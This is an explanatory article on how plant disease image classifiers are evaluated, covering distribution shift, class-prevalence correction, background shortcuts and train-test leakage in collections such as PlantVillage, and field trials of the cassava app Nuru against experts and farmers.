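Comparing pronounced with mild symptoms comes closer to isolating the effect of severity, since the phone and the procedure stayed the same. Recall on phone photos fell from 39% for pronounced symptoms to 17% for mild ones. Mosaic disease was the worst case, with recall of 68% on held-out photos, 34% on pronounced cases and 4% on mild ones. Pronounced mosaic distorts the leaf, which makes it easy to recognise. Without the distortion, the detector often mistook mosaic for brown streak.

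*Assessing a mobile-based deep learning model for plant disease surveillance* (2018), an earlier version of the paper, notes that cassava researchers also have trouble telling mild cases of these two diseases apart. It recommends training on mild cases and suggests confirming the labels with PCR tests, which detect a pathogen's genetic material. More photos will help only where the symptoms differ visibly, because no classifier can separate two infections from a photo alone if they look the same.

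Ramcharan and colleagues also report that accuracy on the phone photos was 80.6% for pronounced symptoms and 43.2% for mild ones. These figures must leave out most of the leaflets that the model drew no box around. Every leaf in the test had one of the three problems, so if each missed leaflet had counted as an error, accuracy could hardly have been higher than recall.

Ordinary use may well be harder for the model, because a farmer in a hurry may take none of the steps the researchers took. They wiped water and dirt off the leaves, shaded them with an umbrella on sunny days, and held the phone parallel to the leaf with every leaflet in view.

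The training photos were taken in fields, in the same country and of the same crop, but performance still dropped. A collection of field photos can still come from the wrong camera or season, or show only severe cases. *Accuracy of a Smartphone-Based Object Detection Model, PlantVillage Nuru* reports that the training photos for Nuru, the phone app that came out of this work, also came from field sites in coastal Tanzania. Growers elsewhere may have varieties that those sites lacked.

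### When a disease becomes rarer

The detector's high precision may also overstate how precise it would be on most farms. The field test had no healthy leaves, so there was little opportunity for false alarms, but most farms have many healthy leaves that the detector could wrongly flag as diseased.

Suppose a classifier has a sensitivity of 95% (sensitivity is another name for recall) and a specificity of 95%, meaning that it calls 95% of healthy leaves healthy. Bayes' rule gives the chance that a leaf it flags really is diseased:

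P(diseased | flagged) = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

Suppose a classifier correctly labels 95% of diseased leaves and 95% of healthy ones. If 500 of 1,000 leaves are diseased, it flags 475 of them along with 25 healthy leaves, so a positive result is right 95% of the time. If only 20 of the 1,000 are diseased, it flags 19 of them along with 49 healthy leaves, so a positive result is right only 28% of the time. Accuracy is 95% in both cases, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would miss that a farmer who sprayed after every warning would usually be treating healthy leaves.

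The relevant prevalence is the share of users' photos that show the disease. It is higher when farmers photograph only sick-looking plants than when they photograph plants in every row. Either way, it is unlikely to match the prevalence in a test set whose makers decided how many photos of each disease to collect.

A developer who knows the new prevalence can correct the model's confidence without retraining. A confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1. If prevalence falls from 50% to 2%, the developer divides those odds by 49, which gives about 0.39 to 1, or a confidence of 28%.

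Unlabeled photos are enough to estimate the new prevalence. In the second example, the classifier flags 6.8% of all leaves. If π is the unknown prevalence, then 0.95π + 0.05(1 − π) = 0.068, so π = 2%. Lipton and colleagues extend the method to any number of classes and show that its estimates approach the true values as the samples grow. The method requires that P(x | y) stays the same, that the classifier's answers differ enough between classes, and that every class in the field also appears in the training data.

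### Unseen diseases and mixed infections

Jansi and Kavitha (2026) write in *PEOS-Net* that nearly all published plant disease systems assume every photo belongs to a known class. The review *Embracing limited and imperfect training datasets* warns that collecting data on every plant disease may be impossible, and that unknown classes may often appear together with changes in the images.

*Open-world machine learning* (2024) reports that unknown classes are harder to reject the more they share visual features, such as colour and shape, with known ones. A classifier may therefore have more trouble rejecting a new leaf spot than a photo of a boot, although a farmer needs to know about the leaf spot.

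Fuentes, Yoon and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Accuracy of Tomato Plant Disease Diagnosis Based on Deep Learning*, measured how a detector performs when its training leaves out conditions it will encounter. They trained one version on only the five diseases they wanted to recognise in Korean greenhouses, and another that also learned nine "control" classes, including healthy leaves, whitefly, magnesium deficiency, physical damage and background objects. They scored both versions on the five diseases only, using mean average precision, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 100.

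The control classes raised the score from 89.8 to 92.6 in the greenhouses that supplied the training photos, and from 86.8 to 93.4 in new greenhouses. The gain was more than twice as large in the new greenhouses, as one would expect if the first version was mistaking unfamiliar things for diseases it knew. But the control classes also more than doubled the number of labeled regions in the training data. Fuentes and colleagues didn't try adding the same number of extra disease examples instead, so some of the gain may come from having more data.

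They also report that total confusion, summed over the five diseases, fell from 42.2% to 19.0%, or from about 8.4% to 3.8% per disease on average. However, a control class is no longer unseen once it is in the training set. The experiment shows the value of anticipating what will turn up, but the model would still give a wrong name to a disease that nobody anticipated.

Mixed infections cause problems even when the model was trained on each disease. Softmax probabilities add up to 1, so if two diseases are equally visible on a leaf and the model scores them equally, neither can get more than 50%. Those low scores would look like uncertainty even though both diseases are present.

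*Deep Learning Diagnostics of Gray Leaf Spot in Maize* (Craze, Pillay and colleagues, 2022) used 2,332 photos from maize fields in South Africa. Plant pathologists labeled every condition they could see, and in one photo a gray leaf spot lesion lay inside a larger lesion of northern corn leaf blight. The network only had to decide whether a leaf had gray leaf spot. After training on PlantVillage's maize photos, it was right on 94.1% of held-out photos but only 55.1% of the field photos. Answering "no" every time would have scored 54.2% on the field photos, and the network nearly did that, finding only 5.2% of the gray leaf spot cases.

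PlantVillage's labels are part of the explanation. The collection labels each leaf with a single disease, but when Craze and colleagues examined 100 of its maize photos labeled as rust or northern corn leaf blight, they found gray leaf spot on 44. A network trained on such photos learns to classify leaves that have gray leaf spot and another disease as not having gray leaf spot, and the field photos contained many leaves of that sort. The backgrounds also differed, as did the share of photos labeled with gray leaf spot, which was 13% in PlantVillage and 46% in the field. Concept shift, prevalence shift, covariate shift and mixed infection acted at once, and the experiment can't show how much each contributed to the drop.

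A second network, trained on the field photos, reached 73.4% on other field photos but found only half of the cases. These results may be too high, because the researchers made rotated and mirrored copies of each photo before splitting the data, so copies of one photo could be in both the training and test sets. On PlantVillage, this network raised 157 apparent false alarms among 820 leaves. If the 44% figure holds generally, around 235 of the 820 leaves did have gray leaf spot, so many of the alarms may have been correct.

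### Whether the kinds of shift predict anything

If the only evidence that the photos differed is that the model did badly, attributing the failure to "distribution shift" renames it without explaining it.

The separate kinds of shift are more useful explanations because each has consequences that a researcher can check. Prevalence shift alone can't lower recall, so it can't be the explanation for the cassava result. Developers can also look for most kinds before release. Ramcharan and colleagues knew that their training photos showed only severe symptoms and designed a test for mild ones. Castro and colleagues recommend starting with a full account of how a dataset was collected, including who chose the subjects, what equipment they used to take the images, and who labeled them. For a crop app, each kind of shift would then call for different evidence and a different response.

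| Kind of shift | Evidence available before release | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate | How, where and with what camera people took the training photos | Photos from users' phones and fields; colour and brightness correction |
| Prevalence | Disease surveys; trial photos without labels | Adjusting the model's probabilities |
| Concept | Comparison of labelling rules; second labels for a sample | Relabelling |
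| Severity | Disease stage of the training photos | Mild cases with laboratory-confirmed labels |
| Unseen classes | Lists of local diseases, pests and deficiencies | More classes, several labels per photo, or an option to give no answer |

Unlabeled photos can also help identify a shift after release. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, compare new images with a reference set using both the model's answers and features from a second network trained without labels. If they find a difference, they estimate the new prevalence, resample the reference set to match it, and compare again. The difference came from prevalence if it disappears, and from a change in the images themselves if it remains.

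In tests on chest X-rays, mammograms and photos of the retina, the method correctly identified an average of 85% of prevalence shifts and 89% of acquisition shifts with 500 images. With 250 mammography exams, checking the model's answers alone detected only 25% of acquisition shifts, while checking features from trained networks detected at least 80%. Roschewitz and colleagues produced these shifts by resampling existing collections, and farm photos vary far more than scans do. The method detects a change but doesn't show whether accuracy has fallen.

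Identifying the kind of change matters because the wrong remedy can do harm. Suppose a new phone camera lowers a classifier's sensitivity from 95% to 55%, while its specificity stays at 95% and the true prevalence is 20%. The app would flag 15% of leaves, and a developer who assumed that only prevalence had changed would estimate prevalence at 11%. Adjusting the model's probabilities to match that estimate would make the model even less likely to report the disease.

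Paul found a case of this kind with adaptive batch normalization, which recalculates a network's internal averages from the new photos. The method suits changes in appearance, but it lowered the macro-F1 of one network, ResNet-50, in all six pairings, by an average of 0.119. Across the three networks in the study, the method tended to do more harm when the two collections differed more in their mix of diseases. This fits with the method treating a change in prevalence as a change in appearance, though six pairings is a small sample.

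Some shifts have no general remedy. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* calls concept shift the hardest kind for any learning system, because the training data doesn't reflect the change. Castro and colleagues add that correcting for a difference in how a disease appears requires strong assumptions about what that difference is.

Knowing the kind of shift is also not enough to predict how much performance will drop. In new greenhouses, Fuentes and colleagues' detector lost 3 points without control classes and none with them. On another rice collection, Paul's networks did no better than guessing. Both shifts were changes of place and surroundings, and a description of the photos would not have shown which would be harmless. Finding that out requires labeling photos from the place of use and testing the model on them.

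## How a held-out test can reward the wrong skill

A classifier can score highly on a held-out test in two ways other than by recognising disease, so a high score alone does not show that it will work in the field. It can use a **shortcut**, a feature that predicts the label in one collection of photos without being evidence of the disease. It can also benefit from **leakage**, where information about the test photos reaches the model during training, for instance because the same leaf appears in the training and test sets.

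*Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction* (Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi, 2026) describes a shortcut as a rule that works on the benchmark but fails when conditions change. In one of its examples, CNNs could tell which hospital had produced a chest X-ray, and this affected their predictions of pneumonia because the disease was more common at some hospitals than at others. Such a shortcut would also work on a new X-ray from the same hospital, whereas leakage helps only with test images that the model has already seen in some form. Deleting duplicates therefore removes leakage but not shortcuts.

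### Eight pixels from the edge

Noyan looked for shortcuts in PlantVillage by keeping only eight pixels from each photo, one from each corner and one from the middle of each side. Together, these pixels make up less than 0.1% of the background. They show the colour of the paper and the light falling on it, but none of the plant unless a large leaf reaches the edge of the frame.

Noyan then trained a random forest on the eight pixels. A random forest combines the answers of multiple decision trees, each of which sorts examples through a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the top left pixel is darker than a certain value. Noyan used the software's default settings, trained the forest on a random 80% of the photos and tested it on the other 20%. The forest chose the right label out of 38 for 49.0% of the test photos.

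Noyan compares this with 2.6% for random guessing, but that baseline is too low because the classes differ in size. Labeling every photo as the largest class, orange leaves with citrus greening, would give 10.1% accuracy. The forest's score is still almost five times as high.

As a control, Noyan repeated the procedure on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits centred on a uniform background. The forest scored 11.7%, close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten digits, so the method doesn't produce high scores when the edges contain no information. This is an easy test to pass, though, because the edges of MNIST images hardly vary.

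The edge of a PlantVillage photo can predict the disease because the technicians photographed many leaves with the same disease in one place, so those photos tend to share background paper and weather. Noyan calls this capture bias, a link between label and image that comes from how, when or with what device someone took the photo. It differs from the link between fish and water, which exists in the world and would turn up in anyone's photos.

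Some of the 49.0% may come from leakage instead. PlantVillage has several photos of many leaves, and Noyan describes a random split of photos, not of leaves. If a leaf has five photos and one of them is in the test set, the chance that at least one of the other four is in the training set is

1 − 0.2⁴ = 0.998

For nearly every such test photo, the training set therefore contained another photo taken moments earlier or later on the same paper. The forest could have matched individual photos rather than learned what the photos of a class have in common. Repeating the test with all photos of each leaf on the same side of the split would show how much of the 49.0% remains.

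### Whether networks use the background

The eight-pixel test shows that PlantVillage photos contain information about the label outside the leaf. It doesn't show that any particular disease classifier relied on that information, because the random forest was given only those pixels, while a network trained on whole photos can also use the lesions. The test also doesn't show how much of the drop to 31% on photos from other sources comes from shortcuts.

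To find out what a network relies on, researchers have to test that network. In *Evaluating Contextual Bias in CNN Image Classification*, Dalal, Okonoda and colleagues (2026) trained four CNNs on whole photos from each of eight plant collections. They then tested the networks on 20-by-20-pixel patches, cut from the corners and centre of each test photo and enlarged to the usual size. On PlantVillage, with 15 classes, average accuracy was 12.9%, compared with 6.7% for random guessing. The researchers classify this as moderate contextual bias.

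Unequal class sizes may explain that result too. *Background Bias Assessment and Mitigation in Plant Disease Detection* (Molhi, Gupta and Algumaei, 2026) describes a 15-class version of PlantVillage in which the largest class has 3,209 of 20,638 photos, or 15.5%. A network that chose that class for every patch could have beaten the 12.9% average. Dalal and colleagues checked for this problem only in the four collections with the largest effects. In one of them, a set of Australian weed photos called DeepWeeds, patch accuracy fell from 51.7% to about the level of guessing once they balanced the classes.

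Molhi and colleagues blacked out larger areas. Their network labeled 98.97% of the original test photos correctly, 96.62% when only the leaf was visible, and 23.58% when only the background was. The last figure is above 15.5%, so the network could use some information in the background, although the leaf-shaped hole may have helped it identify the crop. The researchers had also trained this network on leaves with random backgrounds so that it would rely less on the background. They don't report its background-only score before that training, so the result doesn't show how much an ordinary PlantVillage network uses the background or how much the training helped.

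They nevertheless attribute about 76% of the network's predictive ability to the leaf, by calculating

(98.97 − 23.58) / 98.97 = 0.762

Subtracting one score from another can't show how much the network uses the leaf and the background when both are present, because the information they provide overlaps. The subtraction assumes that the two parts add up to the full score, but the leaf alone gives 98% of it and the background alone gives 24%, for a total of 122%.

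A low score on backgrounds alone doesn't rule out a shortcut either. An enlarged patch or a photo with a hole in it is unlike anything in ordinary training data, and the network may respond to it unpredictably. The background might also matter only when two diseases look alike. A more direct test would keep the leaf and replace its background with one from another class. If the network's answers changed to match the new background, the network would be relying on the background.

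### More data or different data

Mohanty and colleagues had checked for shortcuts years earlier by training networks on greyscale photos and on leaves cut out of their backgrounds. The program that cut out the leaves also corrected colour casts, which were very strong in parts of the collection. When trained on 80% of the photos, their best network had a mean F1 of 0.993 on the colour photos, 0.980 on the greyscale ones and 0.993 on the cut-out leaves.

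Neither colour nor background was therefore necessary for a high score. Mohanty and colleagues attributed the low accuracy on outside photos to a lack of diversity in the training set and wrote that "more (and more variable) data alone will be sufficient" to raise accuracy substantially. They did not test this by adding more varied photos.

Noyan objects that removing the background doesn't remove capture bias, because the light and the camera also affect how the leaf looks. A cloud that darkens the background paper also darkens the leaf. The colour casts that Mohanty and colleagues found are a real example, because they change the whole picture.

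To test the objection, Noyan measured how blurred each photo was and trained a random forest on that single number. Accuracy was 11.7% using the blur of the whole photo, 10.0% using only the leaf and 10.8% using only the background. Noyan concludes that removing the background leaves about as much bias as before. However, all three scores are close to the 10.1% from always naming the largest class, so blur may reveal very little about the label in any version. A random forest doesn't necessarily fall back on the largest class, so there could still be some signal. The blur of a leaf also depends partly on the disease, because a leaf with many small spots has more sharp edges than a smooth one.

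Photos from farms support the objection better. *Robust Plant Disease Diagnosis with Few Target-Domain Samples* reports that removing backgrounds did little to improve diagnosis in a large collection of field photos, which suggests that the leaves themselves look different from field to field. Mohanty and colleagues also found that their most accurate network on one set of outside photos, which was trained on cut-out leaves, still reached only 31.40% accuracy. The background therefore can't be the main cause of the drop, which could come from either capture bias on the leaf or a lack of variety.

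Noyan also objects that new photos can introduce new bias, and gives the example of a 2018 study in which K. P. Ferentinos extended PlantVillage from 38 classes to 58. Of these, 28 had only laboratory photos, 18 had only field photos and 12 had both. A network that recognized a photo as taken in the field could rule out the 28 laboratory-only classes without examining the symptoms. The merged collection in *AgriPath* has the same weakness, since at least 20 of its 65 classes have no laboratory photos.

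The two positions are closer than they first appear. Noyan presents Mohanty and colleagues as claiming that more data would overcome the problem, but they predicted only a substantial improvement. Noyan accepts that new photos can help if researchers collect them with great care. They still disagree about whether varied photos are enough, or whether every class must also appear under the same range of conditions.

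### An experiment that could settle it

To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to change the variety of the photos and their link to the labels independently. Suppose a team photographs 20 diseases in different combinations of place, light, camera and background. It trains networks on four equal-sized sets of these photos, then tests them all on one shared set of photos from farms that appear in none of the training sets.

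| Set-ups | Which set-ups each disease appears in | Accuracy if variety matters most | Accuracy if the link to labels matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | One | Low | Low |
| 2 | Both | Low | Higher |
| 20 | One, different for each disease | Higher | Low |
| 20 | All 20 | Higher | Higher |

The deciding comparison is between the two middle rows. If 20 set-ups with one disease each do better than two set-ups with every disease in both, Mohanty and colleagues are right that variety is the main cause. The opposite result would support Noyan's explanation. Both causes could contribute, in which case the differences between the rows would show how much each one matters.

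*Shortcut Learning in a Public Grape Disease Dataset* (Wang, 2026) describes an experiment of this type on a different shortcut. The dataset has 3,288 photos in which people drew boxes around signs of six grape diseases. For five diseases, they mostly boxed individual lesions, and the median box covered between 0.6% and 8% of the photo. For mosaic virus, they often boxed the whole leaf, and the median box covered 43%. No single box was wrong. On the ordinary test, the detector scored higher on mosaic virus than on any other class.

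Wang then ran the detector on 5,156 photos of cassava, maize and tomato. It made 12,221 detections, all false alarms because the photos contained no grapes. Of these, 65.7% were for grape mosaic virus, which made up only 4.9% of the training boxes. The detector seems to have learned to treat almost any leaf as a case of mosaic.

To check the cause, Wang shrank only the mosaic boxes and retrained the detector. False alarms fell by 66%, and scores for the other five diseases changed no more than they would between training runs with different random starting points. A placebo run confirmed that the effect was specific to the class whose boxes had changed. Wang also tried the reverse, enlarging the black rot boxes until the median covered 40% of the photo, and this produced no false alarms for black rot. Box size therefore affects how strong an existing shortcut is, but large boxes alone aren't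 enough to create one.

### Copies of test photos in the training set

Leakage raises a score by making part of the test familiar. If a share d of the test photos have copies in the training set, then

test accuracy = d × accuracy on familiar photos + (1 − d) × accuracy on new photos

The copies don't have to be exact. *PhenoIntel* (2026) points out that two photos of a leaf taken moments apart are different files, so a search for identical files misses them. It therefore also compares how similar the images look. *AgroVisNet* (2026) had five photos of each specimen and put all five on the same side of the split.

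Mohanty and colleagues took the same precaution where they could. They knew which leaf appeared in 41,112 of the 54,306 photos, and they kept all the photos of each leaf together. The other 24% of the collection was unprotected. If the test set had the same proportion of unprotected photos, and leakage let the network get all of them right, it would still have needed to label 99.1% of the protected photos correctly to reach 99.35% overall. Repeated photos of the same leaf therefore can't explain the score. A team that shuffles PlantVillage photo by photo can't rule out that explanation for its own score.

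Augmentation, the practice of adding altered copies of photos to a training set, can also cause leakage if developers make the copies before they split the collection, as Craze and colleagues did. *Towards Reliable Data Augmentation in Machine Learning* reports that this mistake raised mAP50, a detection score based on mean average precision, by as much as 66 percentage points in experiments that included detecting rice pests.

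Some collections already include altered copies of their images. The *New Plant Diseases Dataset* (2022) was made by augmenting an earlier collection. It has about 87,000 images in 38 classes, already split into 80% for training and 20% for validation. Anyone who uses this split needs to check whether each altered copy is in the same set as its original.

Even a test set from a separate collection can contain photos from the training collection, because public collections reuse one another's photos. *Crop Yield Prediction for Punjab, Pakistan* (2026) describes a maize classifier trained on PlantVillage. Its developers looked for photos from elsewhere and chose a set of 4,188 maize photos from Kaggle, a data-sharing website, but 3,852 of them (92%) exactly matched photos in PlantVillage. A classifier that was right on 99% of the matches and only 40% of the rest would have scored 94% on the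 full set. The developers removed the matches, which left 336 photos, all of diseased leaves. These photos can't show how often the classifier raises a false alarm on a healthy plant.

*A Dataset-Centric Benchmark of Deep Learning Methods for Grape Leaf Disease Classification* (2026) found a similar problem in grape leaf image collections. Models trained on one public set performed almost perfectly on others, partly because the sets contained the same images. The *New Plant Diseases Dataset* contained all of PlantVillage's grape photos, and a third collection overlapped completely with the same group.

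In *CropCop*, Ahmed and Abbas (2026) measured leakage between the training, validation and test sets of a merged collection of 117,546 plant images. They found 3,233 pairs of duplicates split across the sets, of which 2,876 were exact copies and 357 were near copies. Each pair can include at most one of the 47,848 test images, so at most 7% of the test images had a duplicate in another set. Leakage on that scale could raise a mediocre score to a decent one, but it couldn't produce a score of 98% by itself. After removing the duplicates and making a new split, Ahmed and Abbas trained a network that still scored 98.51%.

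### Photos from one farm on both sides

Photos of different plants in the same field can also make a test too easy. Wayama, Sasaki and colleagues (2024), in *Investigation to answer three key questions concerning plant pest identification*, measured this effect on photos of leaves from Japanese farms. The 13 classes covered healthy leaves and pest damage on cucumber, eggplant, strawberry and tomato. The researchers filtered out near-identical photos, including any taken less than a second apart, then trained the same type of CNN twice, each time with 9,161 training photos and 2,190 test photos.

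| How they split the photos | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| At random, so farms could appear on both sides | 95.2% | 90.4 |
| By farm, so each farm was on one side only | 36.5% | 34.1 |

F1 fell in all 13 classes. For healthy cucumber leaves, it fell from 91.3 to 6.5, so a grower with healthy cucumbers could have expected many false alarms. Wayama and colleagues note that the photos from the unfamiliar farms had harsher differences in brightness and that the insects stood out less. But the random split also drew test photos from those farms, and the network classified them well when its training set included other photos from the same farms.

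Shibuya and colleagues, cited in *Robust Plant Disease Diagnosis with Few Target-Domain Samples*, analyzed more than 220,000 field photos and found a smaller but still large effect for diseases. Macro-F1 was 98.2% to 99.5% when the training and test photos came from the same field, but only 49.6% to 87.6% when they came from different fields. The loss was therefore at least about 11 points and possibly as much as 50.

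The 223,073 photos in *Robust Plant Disease Diagnosis with Few Target-Domain Samples* were all field photos, and there were four times as many as in PlantVillage, so neither plain backgrounds nor a shortage of images can explain the loss. But they came from just 23 fields, or about 9,700 photos per field, so a network can learn the disease along with whatever else the photos from a field have in common.

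Whether a shared field counts as leakage depends on what the developer wants to claim. If a greenhouse company trains a classifier on its own plants and uses it only on them, photos taken in the same greenhouse at a later date are the right test. If the developer offers the classifier to farmers everywhere, the classifier has information about growing conditions in that test that it won't have in use.

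### Why a random split hides both faults

Suppose a photo collection has equal numbers of blighted and healthy potato leaves, with 90% of the blighted leaves on black paper and 90% of the healthy ones on grey. A classifier that labels a leaf blighted whenever the paper is black is right 90% of the time on the training photos. After a random split, the test photos have the same mix of leaves and paper, so the classifier is right about 90% of the time on those too, even though its rule is useless on a farm, where there is no paper.

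In general, let Q(x, y) be the probability of picking image x with label y from the collection, and let f(x) be the classifier's answer. For a classifier that has seen no copies of the test photos, the expected accuracy on a random held-out test is

Σ Q(x, y), summed over all pairs for which f(x) = y

This formula doesn't include the probabilities of images and labels in actual use, so a shortcut that works throughout the collection can raise the score as much as recognising a lesion does. Repeating the split many times, as researchers do in cross-validation, gives nearly the same score each time, but this only shows that the estimate for the collection is stable.

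Leakage causes a different error. The formula holds only if the test photos are new to the classifier, which isn't true when the training set contains copies of them. The score then overstates accuracy even on new leaves from the same collection. Shuffling the photos before splitting them makes this worse, because it spreads photos of the same leaf across the training and test sets.

The usual check for memorisation fails for the same reason. Researchers compare a model's errors on training and test photos, since a model that has only memorised its training set does much worse on the test. Mohanty and colleagues found no such gap and took this as confirmation that overfitting had not contributed to their results. The check works for overfitting to individual photos if the test photos are new. But it misses shortcuts, which lower both error rates equally, and memorisation when the test set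 contains copies of training photos.

Ahmed and Abbas tested for both faults after cleaning their collection. They trained a classifier to tell whether an image belonged to the training, validation or test set. It was right 32.76% of the time, about the same as guessing, so by that measure the split was well mixed. They also tried to predict the plant-health label, one of 120, from the borders and framing of the images alone. That worked for 23.74% of images, compared with about 4% for always naming the largest class. Accuracy was 20.62% using image dimensions and similar technical data, and 30.59% using thumbnails of 16 by 16 pixels. The thumbnails may preserve some real symptoms, such as a yellow leaf, but borders and file data have little to do with disease. Ahmed and Abbas therefore present their network's 98.51% as an internal result and make no claim about farms that the collection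 doesn't cover.

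## What field trials of working apps measure

When researchers test a finished app on a farm, they use plants that were not in its training data, which removes most of the leakage that a random split allows. They still have to diagnose each plant, decide whether to score leaves, plants or fields, and choose what to compare the app with.

Latifa Mrisho and colleagues tested the cassava app Nuru in *Accuracy of a Smartphone-Based Object Detection Model, PlantVillage Nuru* (2020). After a user holds the phone over several leaves of a plant, the app gives an overall diagnosis and advice without an internet connection. The trial covered versions from 2018 and 2020, so its scores apply to past versions of the app. The study also came from the app's developers. The International Institute of Tropical Agriculture (IITA) and Penn State helped to build Nuru, and most of the study's authors worked at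 one or the other. They include Hughes, as well as Ramcharan and McCloskey, who had worked on the earlier cassava detector.

### Whether the labels are true

Most field tests use an expert's visual diagnosis as the correct answer. To check how reliable these diagnoses are, Mrisho and colleagues had two experts with at least three years' experience of cassava viruses examine two leaves on each of 75 plants. A laboratory then tested the same leaves for the viruses' genetic material.

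| Disease | Virus and symptoms | Virus only | Symptoms only | Neither | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 19 | 3 | 1 | 52 | 95% |
| Brown streak | 35 | 9 | 5 | 26 | 81% |

The experts spotted 19 of the 22 plants with a mosaic virus (86%) and 35 of the 44 with a brown streak virus (80%). Most of the plants they missed had latent infections, in which the virus causes few symptoms or none. The experts or the laboratory could have been wrong about the five plants with brown streak symptoms but no detectable virus.

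Errors of this size can push an app's score in either direction. Suppose an app is right about a share *a* of plants, experts are wrong about a share *e*, and the question is only whether the disease is present. If the app and the experts make their mistakes independently, then

agreement = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

With *e* at 19%, a perfect app would agree with the experts on only 81% of plants. An app that copied all their mistakes would agree with them on 100% and be right on 81%. Nuru is probably closer to the second app, because it learned from photos labelled by IITA's experts and can use only visible symptoms.

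In such a trial, the app is therefore scored as correct if it and the expert both call a plant with a latent infection healthy. This matters for cassava because farmers control the two diseases partly by choosing healthy stems to replant, and a stem from a symptomless plant can carry the virus into the next crop.

Labels can also be based on a whole plot rather than the plant in the photo. For *AgroVisNet*, local agronomists identified diseased plots in advance, and the researchers catalogued each specimen against the record for its plot. This guards against mistaking a temporary stress symptom for the disease, but an individual plant in a diseased plot may have a different problem or be healthy.

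### One leaf or a whole plant

For the main field test, Mrisho and colleagues chose 50 plants. Experts had diagnosed mosaic disease in 15, brown streak in 15 and green mite damage in 15, and the other five had no symptoms. The researchers held a Huawei P10 phone over six leaves of each plant for ten seconds per leaf. They also photographed the 300 leaves and had both the app and the experts diagnose the photos on a screen.

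| Condition of plant | App, one leaf in field | App, one leaf on screen | Experts, one leaf on screen | App, six leaves in field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 59% | 52% | 100% | 93% |
| Brown streak | 21% | 21% | 74% | 73% |
| Green mite damage | 56% | 40% | 76% | 93% |
| No symptoms | 90% | 97% | 97% | Not reported |
| Overall | 49% | 53% | 87% | Not reported |

The 49% counts every leaf equally, while the 53% is a plain average of the four rows above it, which gives the 30 symptomless leaves as much weight as 90 leaves from mosaic plants. Mrisho and colleagues treat how close the two figures are as evidence that a screen is a fair substitute for the field. If every leaf counts equally in both, the app scored about 50% in the field and 44% on the screen, so using a screen seems to have lowered its score by a few points.

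Scoring the app on single leaves put it at a disadvantage, because the correct answer was the diagnosis of the whole plant. Brown streak often leaves the upper leaves clear, and mite damage is prominent only on upper leaves, so some leaves from sick plants showed no symptoms. For this reason, the experts scored only about 75% on photos from those plants. For the brown streak plants, the app matched the expert's reading of the same photo 44% of the time, twice as often as it matched the plant's diagnosis.

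But the experts did far better on the same photos, so uneven symptoms don't fully explain the errors. Severity made a large difference, as it had for the earlier cassava detector.

| Condition | Intermediate symptoms | Mild symptoms | Unclear symptoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 83% | 37% | 57% |
| Brown streak | 27% | 13% | 23% |
| Green mite damage | 80% | 23% | 63% |

"Unclear" here means symptoms that someone could confuse with another disease or a mineral deficiency. The app performed better on these than on mild symptoms, which Mrisho and colleagues attribute to training photos that mostly showed clear symptoms. Each figure is uncertain because it comes from 30 leaves on only five plants, but the app performed worst on mild symptoms for all three conditions.

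The app diagnosed far more plants correctly when it checked more leaves. For mosaic, checking two upper leaves instead of one raised the share of plants diagnosed correctly from 53% to 93%. Brown streak required more leaves: checking three instead of one raised the share from 0% to 27% for upper leaves and from 33% to 53% for lower leaves, and checking all six raised it to 73%. Nuru's developers made six leaves the standard procedure, which is close to how a researcher inspects a plant.

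The study's abstract gives the six-leaf accuracy as 74–88%, but the text gives 93%, 73% and 93% for the three conditions. The abstract's lower figure is presumably the result for brown streak, the worst of the three, and its upper figure seems to be the overall accuracy, which is about 87%. Each condition had 15 plants, so 73% means 11 were diagnosed correctly, with a 95% Wilson interval of 48% to 89%.

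The gain from six leaves may come largely from having more attempts. If the app is right about each leaf with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that it is right about at least one leaf in six is

1 − (1 − p)⁶

For brown streak, with p at 21%, this gives 76%, close to the observed 73%. For mosaic, it gives over 99%, somewhat above the observed 93%, as one would expect if the app's errors tend to cluster on the same plants.

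More attempts also raise the chance of a false alarm on a healthy plant. The app correctly identified 27 of the 30 symptomless leaves. The three failures were on one to three of the five healthy plants, so if one wrong leaf is enough for a wrong diagnosis, the app would have misdiagnosed between 20% and 60% of them. The study gives six-leaf results only for affected plants, so those results don't include false alarms.

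A stricter rule would reduce false alarms but miss more cases of brown streak. If the app named a disease only when at least two of the six leaves showed it, and the results for each leaf were independent, false alarms would fall from 47% of healthy plants to at most 11%. The app would still find 95% of mosaic cases, but only 37% of brown streak cases. Choosing between the rules would require results for many more healthy plants.

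A farmer who pulls up infected cassava needs a diagnosis for each plant, but the decision to spray usually covers a whole field. CottonAce, an Indian app described in Wadhwani AI's *Pest Management in Cotton*, advises farmers on when to spray. Farmers photograph the moths from two traps in a central acre of the farm, the model counts the bollworms, and the app recommends pesticide when the count is high enough that the expected damage justifies spraying. Miscounting by one moth can change the recommendation only when the count is near that threshold, so accuracy per insect would be a poor measure of the advice.

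### Scores for people and phones

To compare Nuru with its intended users, Mrisho and colleagues made a test from 170 photos taken on a cassava farm in Tanzania. Ten IITA experts agreed on an answer for each. The researchers projected each photo for 15 seconds to 60 people, who wrote down a code for the condition they saw. Each cell of the table shows the average for ten people, and "trained" means trained on cassava pests and diseases.

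| Group | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 86% | 21% |
| Extension officers | 49% | 32% |
| Farmers | 23% | 12% |

The app took the same test through a phone pointed at a laptop screen. In 2018 it scored 30% on a Samsung Galaxy 4, 34% on a Tecno Camon CM, 41% on an Infinix Hot 5 and 54% on a Huawei P10. The average of 40% was below the trained officers' score, but the difference was not statistically significant. The field test had used the Huawei, the best of the four, so a farmer with a cheaper phone would probably have had worse results than the field scores suggest.

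By 2020 the scores ranged from 62% to 68% across five phones and averaged 65%, significantly higher than the trained officers' score. Only one phone, the Tecno Camon CM, was in both rounds. Its score doubled from 34% to 68%, so better software must account for much of the gain. However, the second round used the same 170 photos, which IITA held while helping to develop the app. An independent check would need to confirm that none of them were in the newer model's training set.

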